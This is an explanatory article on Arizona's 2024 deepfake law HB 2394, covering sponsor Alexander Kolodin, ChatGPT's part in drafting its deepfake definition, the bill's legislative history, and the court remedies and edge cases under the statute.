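# Alexander Kolodin's Arizona deepfake law and its use of ChatGPT

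## Alexander Kolodin and the passage of House Bill 2394

House Bill 2394 (HB 2394) is an Arizona law that lets people ask a court to declare that a recording or image of them is a deepfake. A deepfake is a realistic recording or image, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed the bill on May 21, 2024. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Alexander Kolodin, then disclosed that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had written part of the law's definition of a deepfake. About two weeks after the signing, *Arizona Lawmaker Uses AI to Craft Landmark Digital Impersonation Law* (Werner, 2024) reported that ChatGPT's role in the drafting was what had caught people's attention. The law is now section 16-1023 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, in the title on elections.

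### Kolodin's career

Kolodin is an election lawyer from Scottsdale. Voters in District 3 first elected him to the Arizona House in 2022. According to the Arizona Legislature's record of the 2024 session, he was vice-chairman of the House committee on municipal oversight and elections, the first committee to hear his bill.

Before that he had worked on several lawsuits over the 2020 presidential election. In the best known, from December 2020, county Republican officials and the party's eleven "fake electors" asked a federal court to throw out mail-in ballots or direct Arizona's electors to vote for Donald Trump. The fake electors were people who presented themselves as Arizona's members of the Electoral College although Joe Biden had won the state. The judge, Diane Humetewa, said the case rested on "anonymous witnesses, hearsay, and irrelevant analysis", as the Phoenix television station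 12News reported.

In 2021, in a second case, Kolodin represented three Republican politicians, Mark Finchem, Anthony Kern and Paul Gosar, in a defamation suit against Charlene Fernandez, who had led the Democrats in the state House. Fernandez had urged the FBI to investigate what Republican lawmakers did around the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The court found that the plaintiffs had sued "primarily for the purposes of harassment" and ordered them to pay more than $75,000 in fees and costs.

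The State Bar of Arizona, which regulates the state's lawyers, investigated four of Kolodin's lawsuits, including these two, and in December 2023 he accepted discipline by agreement. The Arizona Supreme Court's Attorney Discipline Probable Cause Committee approved the agreement by five votes to two, with two members not taking part. Its *Final Judgment and Order* (2023), dated December 11, admonished him for breaking two rules of professional conduct, which forbid frivolous claims and conduct that harms the administration of justice. The committee put him on probation for eighteen months, required him to take five courses on legal ethics and charged him $2,696.15 in costs, but did not suspend him from practice. The probation could end after a year at the earliest, so Kolodin was on probation throughout HB 2394's passage.

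Kolodin told 12News that the people behind the complaints were "radical left wing activists" and that political operatives were gaming the Bar's disciplinary process. He said he had settled to protect his team and let them put the matter behind them.

In 2026 he ran for secretary of state, Arizona's chief election officer. NBC News projected him as the winner of the Republican primary on July 21, over Gina Swoboda (Fuhrman, 2026, *Alexander Kolodin projected as winner of the GOP primary*). His general election opponent was the Democratic incumbent, Adrian Fontes, a lawyer and former county recorder. In *The midterms will decide who runs the 2028 presidential election in Arizona*, Hupka (2026) called the race a choice between a defender of the state's elections and a skeptic, and noted that Kolodin had brought a lawsuit falsely alleging that the 2020 election was stolen.

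Fontes and Kolodin debated on television on August 31. Asked whether Arizona's elections were safe and secure, Fontes said they had been for a long time. Kolodin repeatedly sidestepped the question, according to the Arizona Capitol Times report *Fontes, Kolodin clash over Arizona election security* (2026). He said the issue was how voters saw the system, and that Fontes was responsible for their confidence being at "an all-time low". Fontes replied that Kolodin might consider his own part in that.

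Fontes won the race, which the Associated Press had called by the morning of November 4. With 83 percent of the expected vote counted, Fontes had nearly 55 percent, Kolodin about 44 percent and a Green candidate about 1 percent, Hupka (2026) reported in *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona*. Fontes certified the state's results later that month. Beck (2026) reported in *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says* that he took the absence of huge protests as a sign that the public had rejected such theories.

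### Deepfakes and free speech in early 2024

Given enough recordings of a person, deepfake software can learn the patterns of their voice or face and generate new speech or video in their likeness. The 2024 campaign was the first American election cycle since such tools had come into wide use. That January, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a fake version of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. *Testimony in Support of SB0978* (Hester, 2024), which a Maryland state senator prepared for a similar bill there, includes a transcript of the call with the line "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

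That Tuesday was January 23, and Kolodin had introduced HB 2394 the day before, so the robocall is very unlikely to have prompted the bill. But it was still recent news when the bill came up for its first floor vote a month later. By then New Hampshire's attorney general had described the calls as an apparently illegal attempt to suppress voting, and the Federal Communications Commission had banned robocalls with AI-generated voices (Axios, *How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes*, 2024). Nadya Bliss, who directs a security research institute at Arizona State University, told Axios that people already had trouble telling what was real, and that the makers of deepfakes often want to wear down trust in public institutions. If that is the aim, a deepfake can succeed even if few people believe it for long.

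Some existing laws applied to deepfakes. Fontes, whose office had run an exercise in December 2023 for state and federal officials to practice responding to them, pointed to the laws against voter suppression and election disruption. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2394* also lists the state's felony of criminal impersonation as background to the bill. That crime requires an intent to defraud, which someone who fakes a candidate's voice to embarrass the candidate may not have. Fontes called Kolodin's bill a good start but wanted stricter laws against election misinformation.

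The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits stricter laws because it forbids government, including state government, to abridge freedom of speech. American courts give political speech their strongest protection, and a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honors. Fraud and defamation are among the exceptions, but a plain ban on fake videos of politicians would cover satire as well as deceit. A fake released in the last week of a campaign does its damage long before any trial, but a judge who ordered it down at once might be silencing lawful speech. Courts are very reluctant to issue such orders, which lawyers call prior restraints.

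How serious the constitutional problem is therefore depends a good deal on what a court may do to the publisher, and three legal terms matter here:

- A *declaration*, or declaratory relief, is a court's formal statement of what is the case. Nobody has to remove anything or pay anyone.
- An *injunction* is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as taking a video down. A person who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court.
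- *Damages* are money that the losing side pays to the person it harmed.

Arizonans could already ask a court to declare the meaning or validity of a deed, contract or statute that affected them, according to *HB 2394*, a staff summary of the bill by the Arizona House of Representatives. Kolodin's bill extended these declarations to a question of fact, whether a recording is genuine. For most deepfakes, the law offers only a declaration. Injunctions and damages are available only for certain sexual deepfakes of people who are not public figures. Kolodin told Axios that he wanted to balance the fight against deepfakes with free speech, and that a campaign could at least tell voters a court had looked at the evidence and agreed with the campaign. The final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2394* (2024), also requires judges to read the law narrowly, in favor of open discussion of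 public matters and artistic expression.

### Through the Legislature

Kolodin had one co-sponsor, fellow Republican Joseph Chaplik. The version they introduced already covered "any citizen of this state" as well as candidates, though Axios described the bill in February as a measure for candidates. The dates and votes below come from *AZ HB2394* (2024), a history of the bill by the legislative tracking service LegiScan.

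| Date (2024) | Step | For–against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Introduction in the House | | |
| January 24 | House Municipal Oversight and Elections Committee | 9–0 | 0 |
| January 29 | House Rules Committee | 8–0 | 1 |
| February 21 | Full House | 55–0 | 4 |
| March 4 | Senate Elections Committee | 5–2 | 1 |
| May 1 | Full Senate | 29–0 | 1 |
| May 15 | Full House, on the Senate's amended version | 57–0 | 3 |
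| May 21 | Governor Hobbs signs | | |

Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill on the floor. Chaplik missed the February vote, but FastDemocracy's *digital impersonation; injunctive relief; requirements* (2024) lists him among the 57 members who voted for the bill in May. Bipartisan support was usual for laws of this type. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which follows state bills on election deepfakes, found it in every state that had passed one. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists a second Arizona law from the same month, SB 1359, which requires a label on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election.

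The only two votes against HB 2394 came in the Senate Elections Committee on March 4. LegiScan's history of the bill gives the tally but no names or reasons. The two opponents were probably Democrats, because the committee passed an unrelated voter registration bill by the same margin that day, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) for that bill shows five Republicans in favor and two Democrats against. A matching tally on another bill is weak evidence, though. Both opponents seem to have later supported HB 2394, since all nine members named in the Arizona State Senate's *Meeting Notice* (2024) for a mid-May committee session had voted for it on the Senate floor on May 1.

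By then, the Senate had adopted two floor amendments from Wendy Rogers, the Republican who chaired the Elections Committee, one on April 3 and one on April 17. A comparison of the Senate's fact sheet from late February with the final text shows that their largest changes were to the preliminary declaration, a provisional ruling that a judge makes within days and before any full trial.

In the version before the committee, a person could win a preliminary declaration on a *preponderance of the evidence*, the ordinary civil standard, which means the claim is more likely true than not. The final law requires *clear and convincing evidence*, which means the claim is highly probable or reasonably certain. This is stricter, but still below the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A permanent declaration, which comes at the end of the case, still requires only a preponderance. The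 earlier version also let a judge grant quick relief on any ground that the interest of justice might require. The Senate removed that provision, so a judge can grant quick relief only in the situations the law lists.

Both changes make it harder for a judge in a hurry to label a genuine recording fake. Someone worried about free speech would have had good reason to ask for them, but it would be a guess to say that the two dissenting senators did.

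### The emergency clause

HB 2394 was an emergency measure. In Arizona, such a bill needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It takes effect when the governor signs it, as a legal alert in the National Law Review pointed out. An ordinary law takes effect 90 days after the Legislature ends its session. The Legislature was still sitting when Hobbs signed HB 2394 on May 21, so an ordinary law could not have taken effect until well after the July 30 primary.

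The emergency clause required 40 votes in the 60-member House. Republicans held 31 seats, so Kolodin needed Democratic support. The bill received 57 votes, 17 more than required.

The Senate also added a 14-day delay. The February version of the bill would have taken effect as soon as the governor signed it. The Arizona State Senate's *Amended Fact Sheet for H.B. 2394* (2024), from late April, lists it as effective 14 days after the signature. In the final text, the emergency clause makes the act operative immediately, and a separate subsection makes its provisions apply 14 days later. People could therefore use the law from June 4, 2024, eight weeks before the primary. A candidate can seek a preliminary declaration up to 180 days before an election, and by June 4 both the primary and the November general election were within that period.

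## The definition of a deepfake that ChatGPT helped write

HB 2394 lets people sue only over what it calls a *digital impersonation*. The text now in force, the Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, defines this as "synthetic media, typically video, audio or still image" that meets five requirements:

1. Someone used AI to replace one person's likeness or voice with another's, or to simulate a person's likeness or voice in some other way.
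2. The maker intended to deceive people, or to lead reasonable viewers or listeners to believe that the content is authentic.
3. Reasonable viewers or listeners would believe that it accurately shows the person's voice or likeness, and that the person really said or did what it shows.
4. It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression.
5. The person it impersonates neither made it nor consented to it.

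The person who sues must prove all five, including that the recording is not a parody. They must also prove either that the publisher did not reasonably convey that the recording was fake or disputed, or that it would not be obvious to a reasonable person that it was fake. A clear label will therefore usually defeat a claim.

The statute calls the technology "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" but does not define the phrase. Deep generative methods are neural networks that produce new images or sound.

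### Hard cases

What follows are readings of the statute's words. They are not court rulings, and a judge might disagree with them.

If a candidate says on camera, "Some people say we should close the hospital," and an opponent cuts the first three words, the clip shows the candidate calling for the hospital to close. But anyone can make that cut with ordinary editing software, so the clip fails the AI requirement no matter how many voters it fools. An impressionist's fake phone call fails it too, although the same script in a cloned voice could qualify. So the victim of a fake sometimes has to prove how the forger made it, which may be hard with a short audio clip.

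Editing a video with AI does not always make it a deepfake under the law. If someone takes real footage of a candidate and uses AI to add a burning flag in the background, the candidate's face and voice are unchanged. The AI requirement refers only to likeness and voice, so this video is probably outside the law.

The definition covers a scene that AI generates from nothing, but only if the scene impersonates somebody. The words about replacing one person's likeness with another's describe face-swapping, and they fit badly here because there is no original person to replace. The scene is instead covered by the alternative, a likeness or voice that someone has "otherwise" simulated. A fake video of a riot outside a polling place might keep more voters at home than a fake speech would, but if it shows no recognizable person, nobody can sue over it under the law.

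The definition also excludes crude fakes. When Hobbs signed the bill, Kolodin's main example of the danger was a fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft because of the war in Ukraine. He conceded that it was so poorly made that most people realized it was fake, Fischer (2024) reported in *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'*. If most people did, it would be difficult to show that reasonable viewers would believe the video, so it probably does not qualify. Kolodin was worried about better fakes to come. But people had shared the crude one roughly 2.5 million times by mid-April, according to a *Newsweek* figure in KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI*, and Kolodin said some of them took it seriously.

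An unlabeled parody that fools people is probably safe, because its maker did not intend to deceive anyone and the parody exclusion depends on what the video is, not on what viewers think it is. A problem arises when someone else downloads a parody, removes its caption and posts it as real. The statute requires that the video "was created with the intention to deceive", and its creator had no such intention. A literal reading would therefore exclude the repost, even though the person who posted it meant to deceive. A court might decide that removing the caption creates a new work with a new intention, but the text does not settle the point.

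The word "criticism" could cause more trouble than "parody". Most hostile deepfakes of politicians criticize them in some sense. Someone who publishes a fake video of a candidate confessing to bribery could argue that the video is criticism of a corrupt candidate and cite the law's instruction that judges read it narrowly. If courts accepted this argument, the law would do very little in election campaigns. They would probably look for a way to reject it, but the text does not give them an obvious one.

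Kolodin told Fischer that his approach avoids the difficult question of whether a fake is satire, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. A judge has two court days to rule on a request for a preliminary declaration, and must decide in that time whether the plaintiff has shown that the recording is not satire. Kolodin may have meant that a wrong decision does less harm when the only remedy is a declaration.

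The definition explicitly covers still images, so an AI-made photograph of a candidate shaking hands with a gang leader can qualify. An AI-made portrait that makes the candidate look frail is more doubtful, because it shows a likeness but hardly anything the candidate "said or did". A real photograph with a false caption does not qualify.

### What ChatGPT contributed

Kolodin gave much the same account to several news organizations. He told the *Guardian* that he was "by no means a computer scientist" and had struggled with the terminology for the kind of processing that makes something a deepfake, so he asked "the subject matter expert", ChatGPT, for a definition. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* quotes him as saying, "I, the human, added in the protections for human rights", which he said included the exclusions for comedy, satire, criticism and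 artistic expression.

ChatGPT probably wrote most of the wording of the definition's AI requirement, since that is the technical part. The list beginning with commentary and parody came from Kolodin. Either could have written the requirements about intent, reasonable viewers and consent. Those requirements read like a lawyer's work, but ChatGPT could already imitate legal English well in 2024, so the style is poor evidence of who wrote them.

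Kolodin also gave the *Guardian* a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer to what a deepfake is. The newspaper described the answer as similar to language in the bill's definition, in a passage that the political blog Crooks and Liars reprinted. The screenshot supports his claim that he asked ChatGPT and that its answer resembles the law. But the newspaper's description doesn't establish which words Kolodin kept and which he changed, and that information is not public. He may also have had other exchanges with the chatbot.

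### How much the Legislature changed

Kolodin told NBC News that the part ChatGPT wrote was "probably one of the least amended portions" of the bill, a remark repeated in The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law*. To allow readers to check this, the table compares the definition in the bill as introduced, the Arizona House of Representatives' *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief* (2024), with those in the version the House passed in February and the enacted law.

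| Part of the definition | Introduced, January | Passed by the House, February | Enacted, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of media | "typically video or audio" | Same | Adds still images |
| Use of AI | Present | Same words | Same words |
| Intent to deceive | Present | Same words | Same words |
| Belief of reasonable viewers | Two requirements: that the voice or likeness is real, and that the person said or did what is shown | Still two | One requirement covering both |
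| Parody, satire and so on | Part of the test of what reasonable viewers would conclude | A separate requirement | A separate requirement |
| No consent | Present | Same words | "the person" becomes "the impersonated person" |

Kolodin was right about the technical wording. Both chambers passed the AI and intent requirements without changing a word. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Amendments to H.B. 2394* (2024) shows that the first House committee to hear the bill changed only punctuation in the definition. The first of Wendy Rogers's two Senate floor amendments explicitly added still images, though a court might have included photographs anyway because the bill had said "typically" video or audio. Her second amendment merged the two requirements about reasonable viewers, with little apparent effect on their meaning.

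The Legislature rewrote much of the procedure and remedies around the definition. It also left a few other passages unchanged, such as the one that lets parents sue on behalf of their children. This is consistent with Kolodin's claim that ChatGPT's part was one of the least amended.

The parody exclusion became broader after the bill was introduced. Under the introduced bill, a recording qualified as a deepfake only if reasonable viewers would conclude that it was a true depiction and "not merely commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression". A satirical video that viewers took for real could therefore have qualified, if it met the other requirements. The version that passed the House in February dropped the word "merely" and made the exclusion a separate requirement, so a parody is exempt even if everyone believes it is real.

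Kolodin, the bill's sponsor, almost certainly proposed this change himself. FastDemocracy lists a floor amendment by him, which the House adopted on February 20, the day before it passed the bill. The change was the most consequential revision to the definition, and it affected the part he says he wrote without ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether the technical wording survived because it was good. Kolodin told the *Guardian* that people "seemed to be pretty cool with that" part. They may have examined it and found nothing wrong, or they may have left it alone because, like Kolodin, they did not feel able to improve it.

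### The disclosure and the reaction

Fischer interviewed Kolodin about the law when Hobbs signed it, and the resulting report quotes him at length without mentioning ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role became public later that week through NBC News and the *Guardian*. Kolodin told NBC that he "kind of wanted it to be a surprise once the bill got signed." A spokesperson for Hobbs confirmed to KJZZ that the governor had not known AI wrote any part of the bill. Hobbs would not say whether using AI in this way was wise.

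Some coverage treated this as a scandal. The blog Joe.My.God. (2024) presented Kolodin's use of ChatGPT as secret, which is accurate for the months before the signing. A story on the syndication site Nordot wrongly said he "got caught using" ChatGPT, when he had volunteered the information and supplied a screenshot. Other outlets were amused. Irish Legal News ran the story as a light item titled *And finally… fake it 'til you make it*, and Crooks and Liars, usually hostile to Republicans, found the headline funny but thought the bill better than most Republican proposals.

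Bill Kramer follows AI legislation for MultiState, a government relations company. According to MultiState, HB 2394 was the first bill to regulate AI that a legislator had drafted with AI and a governor had signed. Kramer told KJZZ that most earlier bills of this type had been a "gimmick", written for visibility and "a couple of friendly press reports". There was some of this in Kolodin's case too. The *Guardian* reported that he had used ChatGPT partly because it was a fun way to demonstrate the technology, and he timed the announcement for effect. But HB 2394 became a law that people can use in court, which KJZZ's other examples did not:

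- In Massachusetts, a 2023 bill to regulate AI was also drafted with ChatGPT's help. It had not become law when KJZZ reported on Kolodin's.
- In California, legislators adopted an AI-drafted resolution in August 2023. It was a statement and regulated nothing.
- In New York, a 2023 bill carried a disclosure that AI had helped to draft it. It did not pass.
- In Texas, lawmakers used AI in May 2024 to write a report.

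New York legislators knew about the use of AI in their bill while they could still vote against it, but Arizona's governor learned about it in the deepfake bill only after signing.

Kramer and Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor on its faculty ethics committee on AI technology, both thought legislators were probably already using AI to write bills without announcing it. The United States has more than 7,500 state lawmakers, and many have to draft their own bills. Maynard found it "almost inconceivable" that people in policy circles would not use AI, whether or not they admitted it. If Maynard is right, MultiState's "first" means the first that anyone disclosed.

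### Was it a sound way to draft a law?

Kolodin defended his use of ChatGPT by telling KJZZ that several human lawyers had reviewed the language. He also argued on social media that his method was not very different from that of most lawmakers, who rely on the legislature's own attorneys to draft their bills. He added that relying on them "does not usually end well".

He has a point about the status quo, since legislators often introduce text they did not write, some of it from people with a stake in the result. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. ChatGPT's developer also has an interest in AI regulation, but the definition ChatGPT helped write does not exempt AI developers.

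The comparison with legislative attorneys is weaker. A legislator can ask an attorney why they chose a phrase, what it leaves out and how it fits the rest of the state's law, and the attorney is accountable for the advice. A chatbot can answer the same questions, but its explanation may be wrong, and nobody is accountable for it. Being an AI system also does not make ChatGPT a "subject matter expert" on deepfakes, and Maynard noted that writing text and faking a person's likeness are very different aspects of AI.

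Kolodin turned to ChatGPT because he could not write the technical part of the definition himself, so he may not have been able to tell whether ChatGPT got it right. The lawyers who reviewed the definition could judge whether it would work in court, but they may have known no more than Kolodin did about how people make deepfakes. A computer scientist would have been better able to check the technical part.

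Checking a definition is easier than writing one. A legislator with no technical training can compare it with published definitions and try it on examples, such as a face swap, a cloned voice and a generated scene. The wording ChatGPT probably contributed covers all three, and because it names no particular software or type of neural network, it also applies to newer AI video generators. Its main limitation is that it excludes fakes made without AI, which follows from Kolodin's choice to write a law about deepfakes.

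The unqualified exclusion for "criticism", which Kolodin says he added himself, is the wording most likely to cause disputes. Maynard thought the ethics of using AI depend on the user's intent and on whether they take responsibility for the result. Kolodin publicly took responsibility for the definition, but only after the governor could no longer send it back.

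## What the law lets a person ask a court to do

A person who wants a court to declare a recording fake has to file a civil lawsuit in superior court, Arizona's main trial court. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* allows lawsuits by any citizen of Arizona and by any candidate for public or political party office who will appear on the state's ballot. Listing candidates separately matters mostly for people running for president, since almost everyone else on an Arizona ballot lives there. A singer from another state could not sue, even if many Arizonans had seen the fake.

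Plaintiffs can sue only over impersonations of themselves, so a political party cannot sue on behalf of its nominee. They have two years to sue from the day they learned of the publication, or should have learned of it with reasonable diligence. Most must sue in the county where they live. A presidential candidate can choose Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, or any county where one of their party's proposed electors lives.

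The law also limits who can be sued. An online platform is not liable for what its users post. If the deepfake is part of a paid advertisement, the plaintiff can sue only whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for it, so a television station that airs the advertisement is not liable. Coble (2024), who heads the intellectual property and AI department at an Arizona law firm, objected in *Arizona's new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* that a publisher could take money to run a deepfake it knew was fake. The text of the law does allow this. The advertiser remains liable, but that is little help if the advertiser is anonymous or abroad.

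### Labels and obvious fakes

The plaintiff must show that the recording meets the five-part definition and that someone published it to at least one other person without the plaintiff's consent. The plaintiff must also prove either that the publisher did not disclose that the recording was fake or disputed, or that the fake would not be obvious to a reasonable person.

Kolodin seems to have intended a narrower law. Dorman (2024) interviewed him that January for *AZ lawmaker proposes how candidates deal with deepfakes* and reported that candidates would have to prove the intended audience could not tell the recording was fake. That would exclude clearly labeled fakes and obvious ones. Because the law says "either", a labeled fake can still meet this requirement if it is convincing, as can an obvious fake that has no label.

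The earlier drafts suggest that this began as a slip. In the version the Arizona House of Representatives passed, the second alternative was that the fake was "not otherwise obvious". "Otherwise" makes sense only if the plaintiff has to prove both that nobody disclosed the fake and that viewers had no other way of telling, yet the House version joined the two with "or". The Senate then dropped "otherwise" and added "either", which made the broader meaning explicit. Some lawyers still read the law the narrower way. Coble wrote that a publisher could distribute a deepfake forever as long as it labeled the authenticity as disputed.

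The definition excludes an obvious fake because reasonable viewers would not believe it. It usually also excludes a convincing fake with a clear label, because viewers who read the label will not believe the fake and its maker probably did not intend to deceive them.

The gap remains for a publisher who did not make the video and does not know whether it is genuine. Suppose an anonymous account posts a convincing fake of a mayor taking a bribe, and a television station shows it on the news while telling viewers that the mayor disputes it. The video can still meet the definition, because its maker meant to deceive and reasonable viewers might believe it. The station has conveyed the dispute, but the video is not obviously fake, so on a literal reading the mayor can sue the station. The mayor could win only a declaration, and a judge might protect the station by citing the instruction to read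 the law narrowly. Under the rule as Kolodin described it, telling viewers about the dispute might not have protected the station either, but the station would clearly have been protected by a rule that allowed a suit only if the publisher had not conveyed the dispute and the video was not obviously fake.

### A ruling within two court days

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial can file a motion for preliminary declaratory relief along with the complaint. Under the final law, the assigned judge must rule within two days of receiving the papers, not counting weekends and court holidays. The House version counted the two days from the filing of the petition, which may be earlier.

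This fast route is open only if at least one of five further conditions holds:

- The plaintiff is a candidate, and an election for the office is due within 180 days.
- The fake shows the plaintiff in a sexual act, or shows the plaintiff's unclothed breasts, buttocks or genitals.
- The fake shows the plaintiff committing a crime.
- Without a quick ruling, the plaintiff can reasonably expect significant personal or financial hardship, or the loss of job opportunities.
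- Without a quick ruling, the plaintiff's reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

Most people with a serious complaint could probably meet one of these, but the standard of proof is a greater obstacle. The Senate raised it in two steps. According to the Arizona State Senate fact sheet from April 2024, the first floor amendment required clear and convincing evidence only when a plaintiff sought a ruling without notifying the defendant. The second set out the standards for every type of relief, and all preliminary declarations now require clear and convincing evidence.

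As a result, the provisional ruling is harder to win than the final one, which still requires only a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a candidate's evidence persuades a judge that a video is somewhat more likely fake than genuine. Under the introduced bill, which set the lower standard for both rulings, the candidate would have won a declaration before the election. Under the final law, the candidate loses the motion but could win at trial on the same evidence, perhaps a year after the vote. The higher standard protects genuine recordings, but it also leaves some real victims without a ruling when they need one. A failed motion may even hurt the candidate, because an opponent can tell voters that a judge declined to call the video fake, even though the refusal would mean only that the proof fell short.

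Neither the judge nor a jury may consider the findings of a preliminary declaration later in the case or in any other case. Coble complained that this removes the usual benefit of a declaratory judgment, which is that the losing side cannot argue the same question again. That is true of a preliminary declaration, but the section does not remove the benefit from a permanent one. A permanent declaration will seldom come before an election, though, because either side in a contested case can insist on a jury trial.

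Many people who post deepfakes are anonymous, so the law lets a judge rule without the defendant present. The plaintiff must swear to the facts in the complaint and file a declaration explaining why reasonable efforts to formally deliver the court papers to the defendant failed. The judge's order must state when it expires.

The law appears to contain a drafting mistake. A defendant who receives the papers and ignores them has also failed to appear, but the plaintiff cannot truthfully declare that serving that defendant was impossible. Read literally, the law would let such a defendant block a quick ruling by not appearing. The Senate's second amendment probably caused the problem when it took requirements written for orders issued without notice and applied them to all absent defendants. Another subsection says that a defendant's failure to appear "does not preclude" a ruling, so a court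 might well avoid the literal reading.

### An example with dates

Suppose a candidate for the state Senate learned on Thursday, October 1, 2026, that an anonymous account had posted a fabricated video of her accepting cash from a lobbyist. She filed her complaint and motion the next day, 32 days before the general election. The assigned judge received them that afternoon.

| Date | What happens |
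|---|---|
| Friday, October 2 | She files, and the judge receives the papers |
| Saturday and Sunday, October 3–4 | These days do not count |
| Monday, October 5 | First court day |
| Tuesday, October 6 | Second court day, and the deadline for a ruling |
| Tuesday, November 3 | Election day |
| Thursday, December 31 | Ninety days after filing, the deadline for serving the defendant |

If the papers had reached the judge on Monday instead, the deadline would have moved to Wednesday, October 7. Early voting, which Arizona begins 27 days before an election, started the same day, so a day's delay at the courthouse could matter.

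She qualifies for the fast route because the election is less than 180 days away, and also because the video shows her committing a crime. She still has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the video meets every part of the definition. If she succeeds, the judge declares it a digital impersonation. The video stays online, and the platform has no duty to act. She can send the ruling to reporters, as Kolodin suggested when he told Dorman that a candidate might say, "Hey, media, look, we have a court order."

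If nobody finds the account's owner by December 31, after the election is over, and nobody else steps in to defend the case, the court must dismiss the claim and the preliminary declaration expires, unless the judge finds that justice requires otherwise.

### What evidence might be enough

When Hobbs signed the bill, Kolodin gave This Is Tucson an example. If a video appeared to show a candidate with a prostitute in Thailand, he said, campaign workers could give sworn statements that the candidate had not been there, and that might be enough. In other cases, he said, the candidate would need a technical expert.

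The Thailand video is an unusually easy case because it places the candidate somewhere specific. Passport records and a campaign calendar could support the workers' statements. The state Senate candidate in the example above has a harder task if the video shows an ordinary office on no particular date. She and the lobbyist can deny that the meeting took place, but both have an obvious reason to lie.

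A good alibi shows that the event did not happen, but the claim also requires proof that somebody used AI to fake it. A judge may infer the use of AI from a convincing likeness, but a cautious one might want an expert to examine the file, and finding an expert within two court days is difficult.

Kolodin acknowledged that a presidential campaign might have technical staff it could produce at once, but that others might not. He told This Is Tucson that the main concern was to protect the First Amendment, so "we've made it not so easy to do." Candidates for school boards and city councils are therefore the least able to use the fast route, and they are also the least likely to have reporters checking a video for them.

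### Removal orders and damages

A judge can order someone to take a deepfake down, or to pay for the harm it caused, only in a small group of cases. The plaintiff must prove everything needed for a declaration and three more things, all by clear and convincing evidence:

1. The fake shows the plaintiff in a sexual act or shows the unclothed body parts that the law lists. It must also appeal to "prurient interests", meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex, and offend local community standards.
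2. The plaintiff was not a public figure when the claim arose. This excludes even a limited public figure, someone who is prominent only in a particular controversy.
3. The publisher knew the recording was fake when publishing it, or learned this afterward and failed to take reasonable corrective action within 21 days.

The first Senate amendment added the words about prurient interests and community standards. They resemble parts of the Supreme Court's obscenity test from *Miller v. California* (1973), and obscene material has no First Amendment protection. The addition probably makes a removal order easier to defend on appeal, but it also means fewer people can get one. If someone fakes a picture of a teacher lying naked in a hospital bed to humiliate her, the picture may have no sexual appeal. She could still win a declaration, but perhaps not an order to remove the picture.

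Coble called 21 days "an inexcusable lifetime" for a sexual deepfake to stay online, and noted that the judge in the same case gets only two days. The objection is fair for a website that learns of the fake after publication, but it does not apply to someone who makes and posts a fake, because that person knows from the start and gets no grace period. The Senate also made the corrective action more demanding. The House version let a publisher either remove the fake or tell the same audience that it was fake, while the final law lists both steps together.

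Some early accounts made these remedies sound much broader than they are. This Is Tucson reported that people outside politics could seek damages and removal over deepfakes that showed them committing a crime or that harmed their finances or reputation, but the law sets those as conditions for a quick declaration. The National Law Review's *ARIZONA AI LAW ALERT* (2024) said that any candidate or Arizona citizen could get injunctive relief. The bill's short title contained the words "injunctive relief", which may have encouraged the mistake.

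The law leaves other legal claims intact, so the victim of a deepfake can also sue for defamation and ask for damages that way.

### The separate labeling law

SB 1359, which Hobbs signed a week after HB 2394, instead requires the creator of a deceptive deepfake of a candidate to label it clearly as AI-generated if they distribute it within 90 days before the election (Arizona Legislature, *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*). The requirement applies only if the creator knows the deepfake is false and intends to injure the candidate's reputation. Satire, parody and online platforms are exempt.

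Republican senator Frank Carroll, who sponsored SB 1359, first proposed a criminal penalty. Legislators replaced it with a fine to win support, as Fischer reported in *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising*. The bill had no emergency clause and could not take effect before September 2024, so only HB 2394 was available during that year's July primary.

SB 1359 sets the same fine as Arizona's rules on late campaign finance reports, which is $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that (Arizona Legislature, *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension*). Someone who distributed an unlabeled deepfake for the full 90 days would owe $2,025. Colorado's fine is at least $100 plus 10 percent of what the violator spent spreading the message, according to a survey by the Wyoming Legislature (2024). A group that spent $60,000 would owe at least $6,100 there.

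SB 1359 is broader than HB 2394 in that it covers realistic false media made with any digital technology, so it might cover the clip in which an opponent cut the words "Some people say" from a candidate's remarks. The required label would then be wrong, because it must say that the clip includes AI-generated content.

### Use of the law so far

Kolodin said in October 2025 that nobody had needed to enforce his law during the 2024 election cycle, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025). Michael Moore, the chief information security officer at the secretary of state's office, told the newspaper that Arizona had seen only a few fairly unsophisticated deepfakes that year.

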